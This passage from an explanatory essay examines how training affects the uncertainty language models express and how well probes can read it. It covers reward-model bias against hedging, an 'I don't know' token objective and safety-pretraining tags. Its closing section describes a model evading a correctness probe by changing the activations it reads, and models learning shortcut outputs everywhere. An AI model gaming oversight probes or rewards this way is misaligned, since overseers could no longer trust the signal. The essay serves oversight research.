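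If uncertainty behaves similarly, a corpus could affect how much doubt an assistant expresses on average, while post-training determines which questions trigger it, which is mainly what an overseer needs to know. But giving way to a user differs from being unsure, and the base model predicted much more (33% to 94%) for five models that developers had trained by reinforcement learning alone.

Preference training also discourages models from expressing doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that base models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while most assistants did the reverse. They also tested a public reward model, which scores answers during training according to what people seem to prefer. Plain answers averaged 4.03, answers with expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedged answers −1.86. The bias was much smaller in the human ratings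 used to train the reward model, where hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Training may therefore turn a small bias in the ratings into a strong one.

Output probabilities are vulnerable too. In a second pipeline that He and colleagues tracked, confidence rose during both fine-tuning on examples and preference training. Post-training seems to affect internal signals less. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) reports that the direction for truthfulness is very similar in base models and assistants, while the direction for refusal changes. In Olmo 3, preference training hardly affected truth probes. If a corpus did make uncertainty easier to read, the benefit would probably be more likely to last in the activations than in the assistant's words.

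### What overseers could do with a clearer signal

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether people can use expressed doubt. Participants saw hard questions about capital cities and an AI system's answers, and decided each time whether to rely on the answer or look it up. When hedges always marked wrong answers and expressions of certainty always marked right ones, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, five of the first 20 answers were confident but wrong. In later rounds, participants made the right decision only 86% of the time, even though the wording had become reliable again. After a run of underconfident answers, participants recovered to 98%.

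People can evidently learn to use a good signal, and early overconfidence does lasting harm. But each version of the game had only 25 participants, and no real model's hedges are as reliable as the game's. Participants also relied on answers without hedges about 90% of the time, so a model that leaves out its hedges will seem certain.

A gain in average probe accuracy the size of the one Li and colleagues found would hardly change an overseer's work. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a probe flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags 150 answers, and 60 of them (40%) are wrong. If a better corpus improved both rates by one point, to 61% and 9%, the share of flagged answers that are wrong would rise to only 43%.

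### Training a model to output "I don't know"

The special token in *I Don't Know* changes the training objective instead of the text. When the model's top prediction is wrong, the method moves part of the training target from the correct token to the new one. The share it moves is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p(\text{correct token})}{p(\text{top token})}\right)$$

If the next word in the text is Astana, and the model gives it a probability of 0.2 and Almaty 0.6, a third of the target goes to the new token. The team calls this share, $\lambda$, an uncertainty factor, but it is largest when the model is confidently wrong. With 0.01 on Astana and 0.98 on Almaty, $\lambda$ is 0.49. When the model is very unsure, with 0.12 on the top token and 0.10 on the correct one, $\lambda$ is only 0.08.

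The team trained Mistral-7B this way on a billion tokens of the Pile. The table shows the share of the model's answers that were correct and the share of all questions the model answered correctly.

| | TriviaQA: right when it answers (%) | TriviaQA: right out of all (%) | PopQA: right when it answers (%) | PopQA: right out of all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 52.0 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
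| Same text, ordinary objective | 52.2 | 52.2 | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| Original, declining at low probability | 70.4 | 41.1 | 64.6 | 20.6 |
| Original, declining when samples disagree | 68.5 | 52.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
| With the new token | 72.5 | 52.0 | 78.1 | 20.5 |

On TriviaQA, the model declined to answer about 28% of the questions without giving fewer right answers overall, but on PopQA its share of right answers fell by 15 points. The second row is a control showing that the new objective, not the extra text, caused the change. Checking whether several samples agree did nearly as well on TriviaQA without any training, but it takes more compute per question.

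The method is also fragile. Without safeguards, models learned to predict the new token almost everywhere. Even with them, training broke down in the two smallest models, which have 70 and 160 million parameters. The target also still depends on the corpus. Suppose the answer is Almaty in 70% of documents and Astana in the rest, and the model predicts Almaty with 70% confidence. The new token then receives a share of the target only in the documents with Astana. That share averages about 9% over all documents, so the model would still answer "Almaty".

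### Labelling the training text

Another option is to pretrain the model on documents labelled by factual reliability. No published work appears to have done this and then measured the model's uncertainty. The closest experiments label harmful text.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, developed the tags that Sam and colleagues later used. They inserted a warning tag at a random 5% of positions in harmful documents. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, so the tag's probability works as a running estimate of how harmful the text is. While generating, the system compares several possible continuations and drops the half most likely to lead to the tag.

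The team measured how often models complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on school maths, which tends to weaken safety training. The rate was 38.8% for a model pretrained on ordinary text and 43.8% for one pretrained only on the safest text. Adding rewritten harmful pages lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. With the tags as well, it was about 8%. A model pretrained on ordinary text and given the tags only in fine-tuning complied about 30% of the time. Comparing that model with the 8% one probably overstates the tags' contribution, because the 8% model seems to have had all the other changes too.

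Reliability labels could work the same way. If every document in the invented Kazakhstan corpus began with a label for its type, a user could ask for an answer in the style of a reference work and get Astana with 95% confidence. Training would also encourage the model to estimate the label whenever it was missing. But that estimate would be about the source, not about how well the model remembers the fact.

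The form of the label also matters, and labels that work on one kind of prompt may do little on another. Li and colleagues tested two older methods that attach a toxicity rating or a short description to each training text. When the prompt asked for non-toxic text, the two methods lowered toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0 on one test, but only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1 on another.

### Training probes on artificial uncertainty

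Developers may not need to change a model to make its doubt easier to read. Training a correctness probe requires examples of the model being unsure, which are hard to find when it answers nearly every available test question correctly. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) create these examples by damaging a copy of the model. They use either dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the attention layers, or unlearning, which trains the copy to do worse on chosen questions. They then fit a probe to the copy's activations on easy questions and use it on the original model.

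They scored the probes with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. The table shows results for probes that read the activations after the model has answered, on two sets of hard science questions. The last column gives $a(1-a)$, the score for always predicting the model's actual accuracy $a$.

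| | Accuracy (%) | Ordinary probe | Dropout | Unlearning | Constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 0.494 | 0.227 | 0.320 | 0.186 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 | 55.1 | 0.396 | 0.292 | 0.323 | 0.247 |
| GPQA, Gemma-3-12B | 32.3 | 0.598 | 0.531 | 0.330 | 0.219 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 0.423 | 0.219 | 0.281 | 0.232 |
| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 | 68.0 | 0.265 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.218 |
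| MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3-12B | 52.6 | 0.387 | 0.301 | 0.269 | 0.249 |

Both methods improve on the ordinary probe in every row, but constantly predicting the model's accuracy on hard questions beats them in four of the six. This comparison is a little unfair, since nobody would know that accuracy without testing the model, but it shows that most of the gain comes from lowering confidence on all questions. The AUROC results confirm this. Across 12 cases, which also include the probes that read activations before the answer, dropout raised AUROC in six and lowered it in six.

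Artificial uncertainty is therefore an easy way to correct an overconfident probe, but it doesn't make right and wrong answers easier to tell apart, as a better corpus would have to. It can also make a probe underconfident on easy questions. For Phi-4 on grade-school science, dropout raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.181. A developer who still has the base model could instead use its probabilities to recalibrate the assistant, which He and colleagues did with only a few examples per task.

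### Costs

Estimates of how much such training reduces capability vary. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding the documents throughout training lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 49% to 45%, and adding them late lowered it to 47%. Maini and colleagues report no loss on standard benchmarks. But *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) finds that their approach produces less useful models than safety training after pretraining, and calls it prohibitively expensive to repeat for every new model. Each run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. The 4chan runs took no more than 192 hours each, so a first experiment on uncertainty would be affordable even if applying the results to a large model isn't.

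The base model may also get worse in the respect that developers care about. With 10% 4chan text, toxicity rose from 31.2 to 46.1 on prompts designed to provoke it. Steering more than reversed this, but anyone who downloads the model can leave the steering out. The equivalent for uncertainty would be a corpus with more contradictions or more obscure facts. Su and colleagues found that contradictory documents made models much less likely to choose the original answer, so a developer could end up with a model whose uncertainty is easier to read because it is uncertain about more things. Rewriting the documents might help, as it did with harmful pages. A document could explain that Almaty was Kazakhstan's capital until 1997 and that older sources still name it. But resolving the contradiction would also remove the uncertainty that the developer wanted to make visible.

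A signal can also become less informative once developers select or train for it. Suppose a team compares 20 equally good corpora, and chance shifts each probe's AUROC by about 0.01. The best corpus will look about 0.02 better than average by luck. New training runs and a fresh set of questions would expose this. It's harder to detect a corpus that raises the score by making errors follow the topic more closely, because the probe would then do well on any similar test.

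Training directly on the signal is riskier than using it to choose a corpus. If developers reward a model when a probe gives it a low error score, the model can earn the reward by making fewer errors or by changing the activations that the probe reads. The models that learned to output "I don't know" everywhere show how easily models learn shortcuts like this. Choosing among corpora puts much less optimization pressure on the signal, because the model never receives feedback from the probe. Developers who want to rely on a probe for oversight would therefore do better to keep it out of the training objective, and to keep a second probe, with different questions, that isn't used to choose the data.
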